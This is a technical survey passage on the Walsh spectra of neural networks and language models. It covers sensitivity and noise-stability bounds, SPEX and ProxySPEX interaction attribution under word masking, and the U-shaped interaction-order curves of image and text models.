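s/n − a term that shrinks exponentially with width.

This holds in the limit of long inputs, however small the change to the weights. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very sharp minimum of the loss. Random initial weights are unlikely to fall there, and training that tends towards flatter minima will generally avoid it.

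Hahn and Rofin tested this on transformers that learned parity, majority, the first bit or the mean of the bits, for inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for the other functions. They also trained transformers on random ten-bit functions, using only some of the inputs. The learned functions had lower sensitivity than the true ones, especially when there were few training examples. New transformers trained to reproduce the learned functions on all 1,024 inputs had flatter minima than those trained on the true functions.

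Writing out intermediate results removes the difficulty. A transformer can then compute parity one step at a time by multiplying the running result by the next bit. Each step is a parity of only two inputs, and sharpness stayed low even for sequences of about 300 bits.

Average sensitivity is the energy-weighted mean degree, so the theorem also restricts the spectrum. If a function's mean degree is a tenth of the input length, the bound is about 0.1. If the mean degree stays at 50 while the input grows, the bound falls toward zero. The theorem therefore penalizes degrees proportional to the length of the text, but barely distinguishes degree two from degree 20.

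The theorem does not imply a bias toward sparse functions either. Transformers have difficulty learning parity, which has a single nonzero Walsh coefficient, but learn majority well, although it has a very large number of them.

Hahn and Rofin list several open questions. The bounds are not precise for inputs of ordinary length, and they cover only functions with a single output. They apply to encoders, where every position can use information from the whole input, while most chatbots use decoders, where a position can use information only from earlier ones. The theorem also describes the loss around a solution, not how training reaches it. Its inputs are uniformly random bits, so whether the bias helps on real text depends on how sensitive real tasks are.

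### Proteins, processors and digits

Gorji and colleagues also tested their regulariser on four real datasets. Three contain measurements of how mutations change a protein, and the fourth gives the running time of a matrix-multiplication program on a graphics processor under different settings. The inputs had 13 to 236 bits. With training sets of at most 2,000 examples, the regularised networks predicted held-out values better than ordinary networks on nearly all datasets and training-set sizes. They also usually outperformed standard methods based on decision trees.

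The real-data experiments measured only prediction accuracy, not the networks' spectra. The regulariser can improve accuracy by restoring high-degree terms or by removing false low-degree ones, and R² scores are not enough to determine which happened. The experiments on artificial targets show that it restores high-degree energy, but those on real datasets show only that encouraging sparsity helps when data is scarce.

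The spectrum of the target itself is available for one dataset, because other researchers had measured the brightness of a fluorescent protein for all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations. Among the 100 largest coefficients, about 14% of the energy is at degree one, 76% at degree two, 6% at degree three and 3% at degree four. In their supplement, Gorji and colleagues cite the earlier finding that 1% of the coefficients, or about 80, reproduce the measurements with an R² of 0.96. The target is sparse and mostly low-degree. A network that predicted it accurately for all combinations would have nearly the same spectrum, but the networks in these experiments were trained on at most 200 of them.

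On the protein and processor data, Gorji and colleagues also found that shortening a Walsh expansion by removing the smallest coefficients first preserved accuracy better than removing the highest-degree ones first. This supports choosing terms by size for these datasets, but the expansions came from random forests (averages of many decision trees), so the result does not show whether the same holds for neural networks.

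In *Learning Boolean functions with concentrated spectra*, Mixon and Peterson (2015) conjectured that the real-world functions that deep networks can learn have concentrated spectra. They based this on the resemblance between neural networks and logic circuits, since simple logic circuits are known to have concentrated spectra.

They tested the idea on MNIST images of zeros and ones, shrinking each to 5 × 5 black or white pixels. Of the 2,626 parities of degree three or less on 25 pixels, they kept the 150 that correlated best with the labels, omitting duplicates, and combined them with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier. It misclassified 28 of 3,800 test images, or 0.74%.

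This shows that a short list of low-degree parities is enough to tell these two digits apart. The label function's spectrum could still be spread over many coefficients, because the classifier outputs only the sign of a weighted sum. Majority, for example, is the sign of a sum with one term per input, yet it has a very large number of nonzero coefficients. Mixon and Peterson trained no neural network, and they left their conjecture as an open problem.

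### The sensitivity of text classifiers

In text, changing random words often produces nonsense, and a classifier's response to nonsense says little about how it handles real sentences. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell therefore measured sensitivity with plausible rewrites. For a text x and a passage P, they defined

s(f, x, P) = variance of f over plausible replacements for P,

where f ranges from −1 to +1. Each passage can contribute at most 1. The block sensitivity of x is the largest total obtainable by dividing the text into separate passages. Roughly, it counts how many different places in the text would each allow a rewrite that changes the label.

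They examined 15 language tasks, with at least 150 texts for most of them. They used a language model, XLNet, to write ten replacements for each passage. For most tasks, they labelled the results with RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer they had trained further on the task. The measurements therefore describe trained networks on real tasks, although they aimed to measure the tasks themselves.

In sentiment, subjectivity and similar text classification tasks, most texts had a block sensitivity below three. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, because replacing one adjective usually leaves a favourable review. A review that mixed praise and criticism scored 1.88. Block sensitivity rose with length for very short texts and then levelled off. The highest averages were for judging whether one text follows from another (entailment), recognising paraphrases and working out what a pronoun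 refers to. In one entailment example, a change in any of five places could reverse the answer.

The search covered only some of the possible passages, so it underestimated block sensitivity. On 20 short reviews, a complete search raised the average from 1.35 to 1.59. Scores based on human labels correlated with those based on RoBERTa's labels at 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for judging whether one text follows from another. The gap between the two tasks remained with human labels, so RoBERTa's errors were not its only cause.

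These scores suggest low degree for simple text classification. Sensitivity to single-word changes cannot exceed block sensitivity, and for independent inputs its average would equal the mean degree. But words in a sentence depend on one another, so a sensitivity below three does not prove that the mean degree is below three in any particular basis. The scores also do not measure how many coefficients are large, because even a degree-one function can have thousands of large ones.

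A network can also have low sensitivity because it has failed to learn. An LSTM without pretraining performed at chance when judging whether one text follows from another, and its sensitivity was about 0.5 on every text. Such LSTMs beat the majority-class baseline by less on tasks with higher sensitivity (correlation −0.82), while RoBERTa's margin over the baseline had almost no correlation with sensitivity. A strong low-degree bias in simple networks therefore may not carry over to large pretrained ones.

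### Pretrained transformers

*Simplicity bias of transformers to learn low sensitivity functions* (Vasudeva et al., 2024) extended average sensitivity beyond two-valued inputs and reported that transformers had lower sensitivity than other architectures on both vision and language tasks. This supports a low-sensitivity bias on real data, but comparing architectures does not measure the energy at each degree.

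Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, came closer to a spectrum by estimating an upper limit on the energy at high degrees. Their method adds noise to all the inputs at once. It compares the outputs on an input X and a noisy copy Y, where the two have correlation ρ. If the inputs are Gaussian, the average product of the outputs is

stability = Σ ρ^degree · energy,

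with the sum taken over products of Hermite polynomials. Noise reduces the contribution of high degrees most. If the stability falls short of the total energy by a share δ, at most δ/(1 − ρ^T) of the energy can lie at degree T or above. For ρ = 0.9 and T = 15, this is about 1.3δ.

For texts of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), they compared this limit with the one from average sensitivity.

| Model | Limit on energy from degree 15 up, using noise stability | Limit using sensitivity |
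|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |

If these numbers are fractions, at most 2% of the energy of any of the four models lies at degree 15 or above. The paper labels them as percentages, which would make the limits a hundred times lower. Either way, they are shares of the total energy, including the constant term. The sensitivity limit is the mean degree divided by 15, so GPT-2's limit of 0.003 implies a mean degree of 0.045. All energy outside the constant term has degree at least one, so at least 95% of GPT-2's energy is in the constant term. The part of its output that varies could therefore have a considerably larger share of its energy at high degrees than the limits in the table. The Gaussian inputs are also unlike those that real text produces.

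Haris and colleagues also used the gradient to measure how strongly the output depends on each token. Between five and ten of the 256 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, which suggests that part of the concentration comes from position rather than meaning. Every token had some influence, so the models do not depend only on a few tokens.

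A model's function can become less simple during training. When Haris and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in Wikipedia text, its noise stability fell steadily. Rewarding stability kept it high, and the model reached high validation accuracy in about 75% fewer steps. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on natural text learn low-degree interactions between tokens first, and keep learning high-degree ones after they stop improving on the low-degree ones.

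### Which results concern degree, sparsity or real tasks

The table separates the results by the function each study examined and the property it measured.

| Source | Function examined | Evidence on degree | Evidence on number of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Salman | Wide random networks on random bits | Low for shallow ReLU networks, but not for every design | Many, with equal expected energy within a degree |
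| Gorji and colleagues, artificial targets | Trained dense networks on ten bits | Lower than the target's | More than the target's five |
| Hahn and Rofin | Transformers on random bits | A mean degree proportional to input length makes minima sharp | None |
| Gorji and colleagues, protein data | The measurements, not a network | Mostly two | About 80 give an R² of 0.96 |
| Mixon and Peterson | A linear classifier on tiny digits | At most three in the chosen parities | 150 parities are enough to classify |
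| Hahn and colleagues | Trained transformers on real text | Low sensitivity for simple classification, higher for inference | None |
| Haris and colleagues | Pretrained language models with noisy inputs | Little of the total energy from degree 15 up | None |

The evidence that networks trained on real tasks have low degree is indirect, and comes from sensitivity and noise stability. The evidence for sparse spectra comes from a protein dataset and a digit classifier that was not a neural network. Only one experiment covered here computed every coefficient of trained networks. It used artificial targets, and the bias towards low degree made the spectrum less sparse.

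## Walsh spectra of language models when words or sentences are removed

Sensitivity and noise stability limit a language model's energy at high degree, but they do not give the size of any single coefficient. Experimenters can measure individual coefficients of a mask function by removing different parts of one text. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured such spectra on three text datasets, with inputs of up to about 2,000 words. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) is their method for finding the large coefficients.

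### The mask function of one sentence

One of their examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Its six words give 64 masks, each a choice of which words to keep. For every mask, the experimenter replaces the removed words with a placeholder and records a sentiment classifier's score for the positive class. The 64 scores determine the mask function's 64 Walsh coefficients exactly.

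"Never" and "fails" both sound negative alone, but together they express praise. Suppose that, averaged over the other four words, the score is 2 when the sentence has both words, −1 when it has only "never", −2 when it has only "fails", and 1 when it has neither. If a kept word is coded as +1 and a removed word as −1, these invented scores give coefficients of 0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1.5 for the pair. The pair's squared coefficient is 2.25, which is 90% of the total energy of 2.5. An explanation that adds up one score per word would leave out the pair's effect.

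If the model writes an answer instead of choosing a class, the score is based on how much probability it still assigns to the answer it gave to the complete prompt. For pictures, experimenters blur or blank out patches instead of removing words.

Random masks remove about half of the text. Almost all masks of a 1,024-word review keep between 460 and 560 words, and the complete review is 32 standard deviations above the average number of words kept. The spectrum therefore describes how the model responds to half-deleted texts. A surrogate can have an R² of 0.9 on these texts and still mispredict the model's output on the complete text.

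### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

A text of 20 words has about a million masks, which a small model can still process, but a text of 100 words has about 10^30. SPEX uses far fewer by assuming that only a few coefficients are large and choosing masks that make those coefficients identifiable.

SPEX begins by sorting the coefficients into groups. It draws b random sets of words and runs the model on all 2^b masks made by flipping any combination of these sets, where flipping a word removes it if it was there and restores it if it was not. As in Gorji and colleagues' regulariser, a short Walsh transform of the scores then gives the sum of the coefficients in each of 2^b groups, or 256 groups when b = 8. If a group has one large coefficient and the rest are close to zero, the sum roughly equals the large one but does not show which words it belongs to.

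To identify the words, SPEX repeats all the runs with some extra words flipped in every mask. This changes the sign of only those coefficients whose sets contain an odd number of the flipped words. For example, flipping only "never" changes the sign of a group's sum when the set for its large coefficient contains "never". Flipping each of the n words in turn would identify the whole set, but would require repeating the runs n times.

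Shifts that flip many words at once need fewer. SPEX takes them from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that engineers developed to repair messages damaged in transmission. About t · log₂ n shifts are enough to identify any set of up to t words. The small coefficients in a group act as noise and can reverse some of the signs. Basic decoding is certain to succeed if

number of words in the set + number of wrong signs ≤ t.

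A refinement that tries changing the least certain signs first can sometimes go beyond this limit.

SPEX groups the coefficients in three independent ways, so two large coefficients that share a group in one grouping are probably in different groups in another. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the group sums in all three groupings. This may leave another group with only one large coefficient, and the search continues until SPEX finds no more.

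SPEX runs the model about 3 · 2^b · t · log₂ n times. With b = 8 and t = 5, the settings for the main results, this comes to 21,504 runs for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 inputs. A regression on all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 words would have at least ten times as many unknowns as SPEX has runs.

### Energy by degree on short inputs

Kang and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, on 160 film reviews. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of two reading tests, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the researchers removed whole sentences from those articles. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting over a paragraph, and for these the researchers removed words.

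They compared SPEX with several other methods, one of which fits the best polynomial of a chosen degree d to the scores. The comparison was meant to rank the methods, but it also gives the energy at each degree. This polynomial keeps the mask function's coefficients up to degree d, so its R² is the share of the variance at degrees 1 to d, apart from estimation error. The table gives these shares, averaged over the inputs in each group. Blank cells mark degrees with too many terms to fit.

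| Inputs | Degree 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | |
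| Random function of 12 inputs | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Estimation error matters little in the shortest groups, because a text with 14 parts or fewer has fewer possible masks than runs. The error grows with the number of terms. In ordinary regression, fitting p terms to m masks lowers the R² by roughly p/m of the unexplained variance. A degree-three fit to 24 sentences has 2,324 terms and 21,504 masks, so the true share for that HotpotQA group is probably nearer 0.75 than 0.72.

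The spectra of the short reviews are clearly low-degree, with 84% of the variance on single words and another 12% on pairs. The share on single words falls as reviews get longer, but pairs make up most of the difference. HotpotQA has much more variance at higher degrees. In its shortest group, 25% is at degree two, 14% at degree three, 7% at degree four and about 16% above that. This is still far from random, because about 84% of the variance is at degree four or below, compared with 64% for a random function of eight inputs and 6% for one of fifteen.

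Kang and colleagues note that at most three sentences are enough to answer any HotpotQA question, and they use three as the maximum degree when comparing interactions with human labels. If the model's score were high with all three sentences present and low otherwise, 43% of the variance would be at degree one, 43% at degree two and 14% at degree three. The measured spectrum has 23% of the variance above degree three, much more than estimation error can explain. The model's score therefore depends on the sentences in a more complicated way than is needed to answer the question. One possible reason is that the score measures the probability of the answer's exact wording, and other sentences can also affect that probability.

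These short inputs also provide evidence of sparsity. A 12-word review has 4,095 coefficients, of which 78 have degree one or two, so 78 terms would typically reach an R² of about 0.96. On the shortest HotpotQA inputs, SPEX reached 0.87 with 108 terms on average, while the complete degree-four fit, which has 793 terms for 12 sentences, reached 0.84. The energy must therefore be concentrated on some of the sets within each degree. Explaining the last few percent of the variance takes many more terms. For the shortest reviews, SPEX reached an R² of 1.00 with an average of 370 coefficients, and it used on average 37% of those available.

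### Longer inputs

For longer texts, only the degree-one fit and SPEX are feasible.

| Inputs | R² of degree-one fit | R² of SPEX | Coefficients SPEX found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.30 | 0.51 | 56 |
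| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 57 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 36 |

The longest reviews have at least 1,024 words, so 82 coefficients are fewer than one for every twelve words. A surrogate with these coefficients reaches an R² of 0.71, while the degree-one fit, which has a coefficient for every word, reaches 0.59. A surrogate's R² can't exceed the share of variance on its terms, so at least 71% of the variance lies on about 82 coefficients out of at least 2^1024. This bound doesn't depend on the search's assumptions about the spectrum, because the R² comes from 10,000 random test masks. Single words account for only about 60% of the variance, so around a tenth or more must lie on combinations of words.

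But these figures are well below the 90% threshold for sparsity. On DROP, R² ranges from 0.48 to 0.67, including the shortest group (0.58 with 77 terms), so about a third to a half of the variance is unexplained.

Shapley values, a popular way of scoring individual words, did much worse on this measure. On the longest reviews, a surrogate built from them had an R² of −17, so its predictions were far worse than always predicting the average score. With +1 for kept words, the Shapley value of word i is

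2 · Σ f̂(S)/|S|, over the sets S of odd size that contain i.

A word's Shapley value mixes its single-word coefficient with coefficients of degree three, five and so on. Shapley values are designed to add up to the effect of the complete text, and do not necessarily predict the effect of random masks.

### What the missing variance could be

Some of the missing energy may be at high degree. With t = 5, basic decoding can recover a coefficient on two words with up to three wrong signs, but a coefficient on five words only if every sign is right. Kang and colleagues chose this setting because most of the coefficients they encountered had a degree below five. A search with this limit cannot rule out higher-degree coefficients. The limit matters little when the R² is close to 1, as on the short reviews, because little energy is missing. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion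 Models* (2026) later applied *SPEX* to models that generate proteins, also with a maximum degree of five. It reports that relatively few coefficients gave a high R², with most of the variance at low degrees.

The missing energy may also be spread over many small coefficients. With 256 groups, the average group holds 0.4% of the total energy, and a coefficient must clearly exceed the rest of its group for SPEX to get enough of its signs right. As SPEX subtracts the large coefficients, the energy left in the groups falls. On the longest reviews, where 29% of the variance is missing, it would end at around 0.1% of the total per group. The missing variance could consist of a few hundred coefficients of that size or billions of tiny ones.

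Crowding causes a similar problem for larger coefficients. If s coefficients of equal size fall at random into 256 groups, the chance that a given one is alone in its group is about e^(−s/256). With three groupings, the chance that it is alone at least once is 97% for s = 100, but only 6% for s = 1,000. Subtracting coefficients helps only after the search has found enough of them to get started.

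For this reason, the number of coefficients that SPEX finds does not measure how many are large. As the reviews get longer, the number falls from 370 to 82, but the R² also falls, from 1.00 to 0.71, so the smaller number is not good evidence that the model handles long reviews more simply. If the energy were spread more thinly in longer reviews, fewer coefficients would stand out and SPEX would find fewer of them.

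On HotpotQA, SPEX misses some low-degree energy. For inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, its 96 terms reached 0.67, while the complete degree-three fit reached 0.72. For 32 to 63 sentences, its 79 terms reached 0.57, while the complete degree-two fit reached 0.59. At least a few percent of the variance therefore lies on small sets of sentences that SPEX either did not find or estimated badly. SPEX can estimate a coefficient badly because it works from a sum that also contains the other coefficients in the group.

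Kang and colleagues also cite earlier work as evidence that such functions are sparse, including Yang and Salman's results on random networks. In those networks, all parities of the same degree have equal expected energy. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also reports sparse interactions in language models, but it counts conjunctions and disjunctions of words rather than parities.

### ProxySPEX and the 200 coefficients

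Tens of thousands of runs per text take a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about a tenth as many runs to reach the same faithfulness. They run the model on random masks, train gradient-boosted trees to predict its scores, and compute the Walsh coefficients from the trees. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

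Converting a tree into parities is simple. Suppose that a tree first checks whether the text contains a certain word, whose input is x = +1 if it does and −1 if it does not. Let K be the prediction of the branch for texts with the word, and R that of the branch for texts without it. The tree then computes

½(K + R) + ½(K − R) · x.

K and R are smaller trees, so the same step applies to them until only constants remain. A tree that checks at most d words on any path has at most 4^d nonzero coefficients and none above degree d. The full set of trees can still have very many coefficients, so ProxySPEX keeps the largest and, if this helps, refits their values to the scores.

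Butler and colleagues report that about 200 coefficients give "equivalent faithfulness" on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned pictures, meaning the same faithfulness as the trees before shortening. If the trees have an R² of 0.7, the 200 coefficients also have an R² of about 0.7. The result shows how far one can compress the surrogate. The figure of 200 excludes coefficients from the part of the model's function that the trees failed to learn, which is where many small coefficients would be.

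With the same number of masks, ProxySPEX was generally more faithful than SPEX, so a better method could recover some of the variance that SPEX missed in the earlier experiments. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that ProxySPEX loses accuracy by discarding so many coefficients. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes interactions directly from the trees and, where this helps, corrects them using the trees' remaining errors. It estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets of text, pictures, tables and graphs. One of the two kinds of interaction they studied, the Banzhaf interaction, is a Walsh coefficient multiplied by a power of −2 that depends only on its degree, so better estimates of it are also better estimates of the spectrum. However, the accuracy of individual coefficients does not determine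 how many of them are large.

### Large interactions that build on smaller ones

Boosted trees work well because the large coefficients tend to be nested. If the coefficient on a set of three words is large, those on some of its pairs and single words usually are too. Butler and colleagues measured this with the direct subset rate. For each set with one of the k largest coefficients, they removed one input at a time and found the share of the resulting smaller sets that were also among the k. The rate is the average of these shares. If the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three sets score 1. The last scores ½ because {1} is on the list but {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8.

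This rate was consistently above 80% on 20 inputs from the film reviews and captioned pictures. However, a single word always scores 100% if the constant term is on the list, because removing the word leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the constant term. If 60 of the 100 largest coefficients belonged to single words or the empty set and the other 40 averaged only 50%, the overall rate would still be 80%.

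The staircase rate is the share of listed sets that one can build by adding one input at a time, with each intermediate set also on the list. It was close to 100%, so nearly every large interaction extended a smaller one. The strictest measure, which requires every subset of a set to be on the list, was lower and fell as the list grew longer.

Butler and colleagues made these measurements after running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. In the earlier experiments, SPEX averaged an R² of 0.76 on reviews of similar length, so reaching 0.9 must have taken more masks or easier reviews. If more masks were enough, the spectra for these reviews are sparser than the earlier figures suggest. Either way, the measurements describe spectra that SPEX can recover almost completely. SPEX could not have exceeded 0.9 on a function with much of its energy at high degree or spread over a great many small coefficients.

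Trees also introduce a bias. Each split is chosen by how much it improves the prediction, so trees easily miss a pair of words if neither matters alone. Butler and colleagues tested this on an artificial function with ten coefficients, each on a random set of five inputs, and none on smaller sets. The function is very sparse, yet the trees fitted it poorly. A low R² for ProxySPEX therefore does not prove that a model's spectrum is dense, and the nested interactions it finds are partly what one would expect from the method.

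### Pictures and attention heads

The captioned pictures came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Butler and colleagues divided each picture into 48 patches and treated every patch and every word of the caption as an input, for 60 to 85 in total. They analyzed the training loss of CLIP, which measures how well the model matches pictures with their own captions. They found the same nested structure as in the reviews. ProxySPEX's fit kept improving as the number of masks grew, whereas the fit with one coefficient per input levelled off. The loss therefore had energy on combinations of patches and words, which scores for individual inputs cannot capture.

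Kang and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They divided a photograph into a grid of 48 cells, blurred some of them, and measured the probability of the model's original answer, "A dog playing with a basketball." The dog and the ball together raised this probability by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Different parts of the dog together raised it by less than the sum of theirs, because one part is largely redundant when another is visible. This example is a single picture, and they give no R² for it, so it doesn't show how much of the variance these interactions account for.

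A mask can also remove parts of the model instead of parts of the input. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used accuracy on 120 history questions as the score. Each experiment covered the 96 heads of three neighbouring layers. In the fitted spectra, interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, had a larger share of the energy in the deeper layers. The same network can therefore have mask functions with quite different spectra, depending on what the experimenter removes.

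### Exact spectra of larger models

With few enough inputs, running the model on every possible prompt avoids both the search and the sampling error. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) did this in *Model Hypnosis*, swapping words instead of removing them. Each prompt contained a list of ten animals, with two options for each position, followed by an unrelated question with two possible answers. The score was the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The scores of the 1,024 possible prompts determine all 1,024 Walsh coefficients.

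For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 87.3% of the variance was at degree one and 96.8% was at degrees one and two combined, averaged over 16 choices of animals. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 95.2% was at degrees one and two. A random function of ten inputs would have about 5% of its variance at those degrees. Lists of 12 and 14 animals gave similar results, and so did ten sentences that each had two alternative wordings.

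These spectra are also sparse, because only 55 of the 1,023 coefficients for ten inputs have degree one or two. They resemble those of the short film reviews, although the models are more than twice the size of the one Kang and colleagues used for HotpotQA. But the animals had nothing to do with the question, so the model did not need to combine them to answer it. HotpotQA questions do require combining facts, which may be why their spectra have more energy at higher degrees. Swapping also keeps the prompt grammatical, whereas removing half the sentences can remove facts the model needs. Exact spectra of the larger models on HotpotQA would help separate the effects of the task, the model and the kind of change to the text.

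### From random masks to the complete text

People usually want to know how a model responds to the complete text, but most of the results above come from texts with about half their parts missing. One check is to remove words that the surrogate selects from the complete text and measure how much the model's output changes. On longer inputs, removing the words SPEX chose changed the output more than removing words chosen by methods that score each word separately. On shorter film reviews, SPEX did about as well as degree-two methods. Removing the words ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen by a fit with one coefficient per word. The large coefficients under random masks therefore carry some information about the complete text, but this check involves only a few removals and does not give an R² for nearly complete texts.

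Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions in HotpotQA with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences the annotators had marked. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations list individual sentences, while SPEX returns combinations. Agreement with the annotations can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combines them as the coefficients suggest.

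In another example, Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct correctly answered that one should not pull the lever in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX gave negative coefficients to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever might cause physical strain. The strain is another reason not to pull the lever, so the sentence should help the model answer correctly. But when Kang and colleagues deleted it, accuracy rose to 20.8%, so the coefficients correctly predicted the effect of a change to the complete prompt.

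Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, start from the complete prompt instead. They give each token a weight, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), that reduces the model's attention to it, and expand the model's output in powers of these weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, the coefficients shrank with degree. This is a kind of low-degree structure, but it applies near the complete prompt and uses powers of the weights rather than parities.

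The two expansions can differ even for a simple function. Suppose that two sentences each contain the answer to a question, and that the model's score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. If w₁ and w₂ equal 1 when the corresponding sentence is removed and 0 when it is kept, the score is 1 − w₁w₂. The expansion around the complete prompt has no degree-one term, because removing either sentence alone doesn't change the score. Under random masks, the Walsh expansion has three non-constant terms with equal energy, one for each sentence and one for the pair, so two-thirds of the variance is at degree one.

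## Interaction order in image and text models

A Walsh spectrum averages over masks that remove about half of an input. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, instead measured how the joint effect of two parts of an input depends on how many other parts remain. The effect was strong when almost none or almost all of the other parts were visible, and weak in between. They conclude that networks easily learn simple and very complex interactions but have trouble with those of medium complexity. Their "order" is the number of other parts that remain, not Walsh degree, so the result does not imply that a Walsh spectrum has energy at low and high degrees and a gap in the middle.

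### Two patches and their context

Cut a picture into n patches and choose two of them, i and j. The other patches that stay visible form the context S. Let v(S) be the network's score for the correct class when only the patches in S are visible and average values fill the rest. The joint effect of i and j in this context is the second difference

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

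If revealing patch i raises the score by 0.3 when patch j is hidden and by 0.4 when patch j is visible, the second difference is 0.1. It is zero when the effects of the two patches add up.

The interaction of order m, written I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j), is the average of Δv over all contexts of exactly m patches, where m runs from 0 to n − 2. To get one curve per network, Deng and colleagues average the absolute value of I⁽ᵐ⁾ over pairs and pictures, then divide by the mean over all orders. The curve therefore shows only the relative strength of interactions of each order.

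The experiments covered convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet. They also included networks that recognise 3D shapes, four language models (BERT, DistilBERT, XLNet and ALBERT) on three text classification tasks, and dense networks on two tabular datasets. All the curves were U-shaped, high when m was below a tenth of n or above nine tenths, and low when it was near half. The shape appeared by the tenth epoch and changed little afterwards.

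Averaging over every context is infeasible for images, so Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) sampled contexts in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, an earlier version of the work. They divided each picture into 16 × 16 patches, took 50 pictures per network and 200 pairs of nearby patches per picture, and sampled 100 contexts for each of 13 orders.

### Why training might neglect the middle

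Deng and colleagues explain the curve by how gradients combine. The score for a complete picture is an exact weighted sum of the interactions of all orders, plus the separate effects of the patches and a constant. The gradient that changes the network's weights therefore splits into the same parts. The part for I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) is an average over contexts, and there are C(n−2, m) contexts of size m. With ten patches, there is one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but there are 70 of size 4. If the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, most of them cancel in the average. They prove that the learning strength at order m is then proportional to

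F(m) = (n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)) · 1/√C(n−2, m).

The first factor is the weight of order m in the sum for the complete picture. The second makes the middle orders weak.

The proof in the 2021 paper assumes that the gradients average to zero at every order, which Deng and colleagues checked empirically. It also assumes that gradients from different contexts are independent. This is doubtful for images, because two contexts that share most of their patches will often produce similar gradients.

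With 256 patches, the formula makes the middle order nearly 10³⁸ times weaker than order zero, a far deeper dip than in any measured curve. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n with a much smaller number, arguing that networks' features are highly redundant. The theoretical curve then fits the measured one closely, but the fit is weaker evidence for the theory because they chose the smaller number to improve it.

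Sampling also limits how deep a dip they could have observed. Even if the true interaction were zero, the average of 100 unrelated second differences would typically be about a tenth the size of a single one. The 2021 paper reports that repeated estimates agree closely, but this doesn't rule out such an error, because taking absolute values would inflate every estimate by a similar amount.

### From context size to Walsh degree

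The order m counts the patches around a pair, whereas Walsh degree counts the inputs in a parity. A short derivation connects the two. Code a visible patch as +1 and a hidden one as −1, and let f̂(T) be the mask function's Walsh coefficient on the set T. A parity that contains only one of the two patches, or neither, cancels out of the second difference. For a parity that contains both, the four terms have the same value and add up. Hence

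Δv(i, j, S) = 4 · Σ f̂(T) · (sign of T in S), over the sets T that contain both i and j.

The sign is +1 if the context hides an even number of T's other members and −1 if it hides an odd number. Averaging over all contexts of size m replaces each sign with its average, which depends only on m and on the number u of other members. This average is a normalised Krawtchouk polynomial, K_u(m), so

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = 4 · Σ f̂(T) · K_u(m), where u = degree of T − 2.

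K_u is 1 when all the other patches are visible. When they are all hidden, it is 1 for even u and −1 for odd u. For most degrees, positive and negative signs are about equally common near the middle order, so K_u is close to zero there. Exceptions include parities that contain nearly all the patches and u = 0, the parity of the pair alone, for which K_u is 1 at every order.

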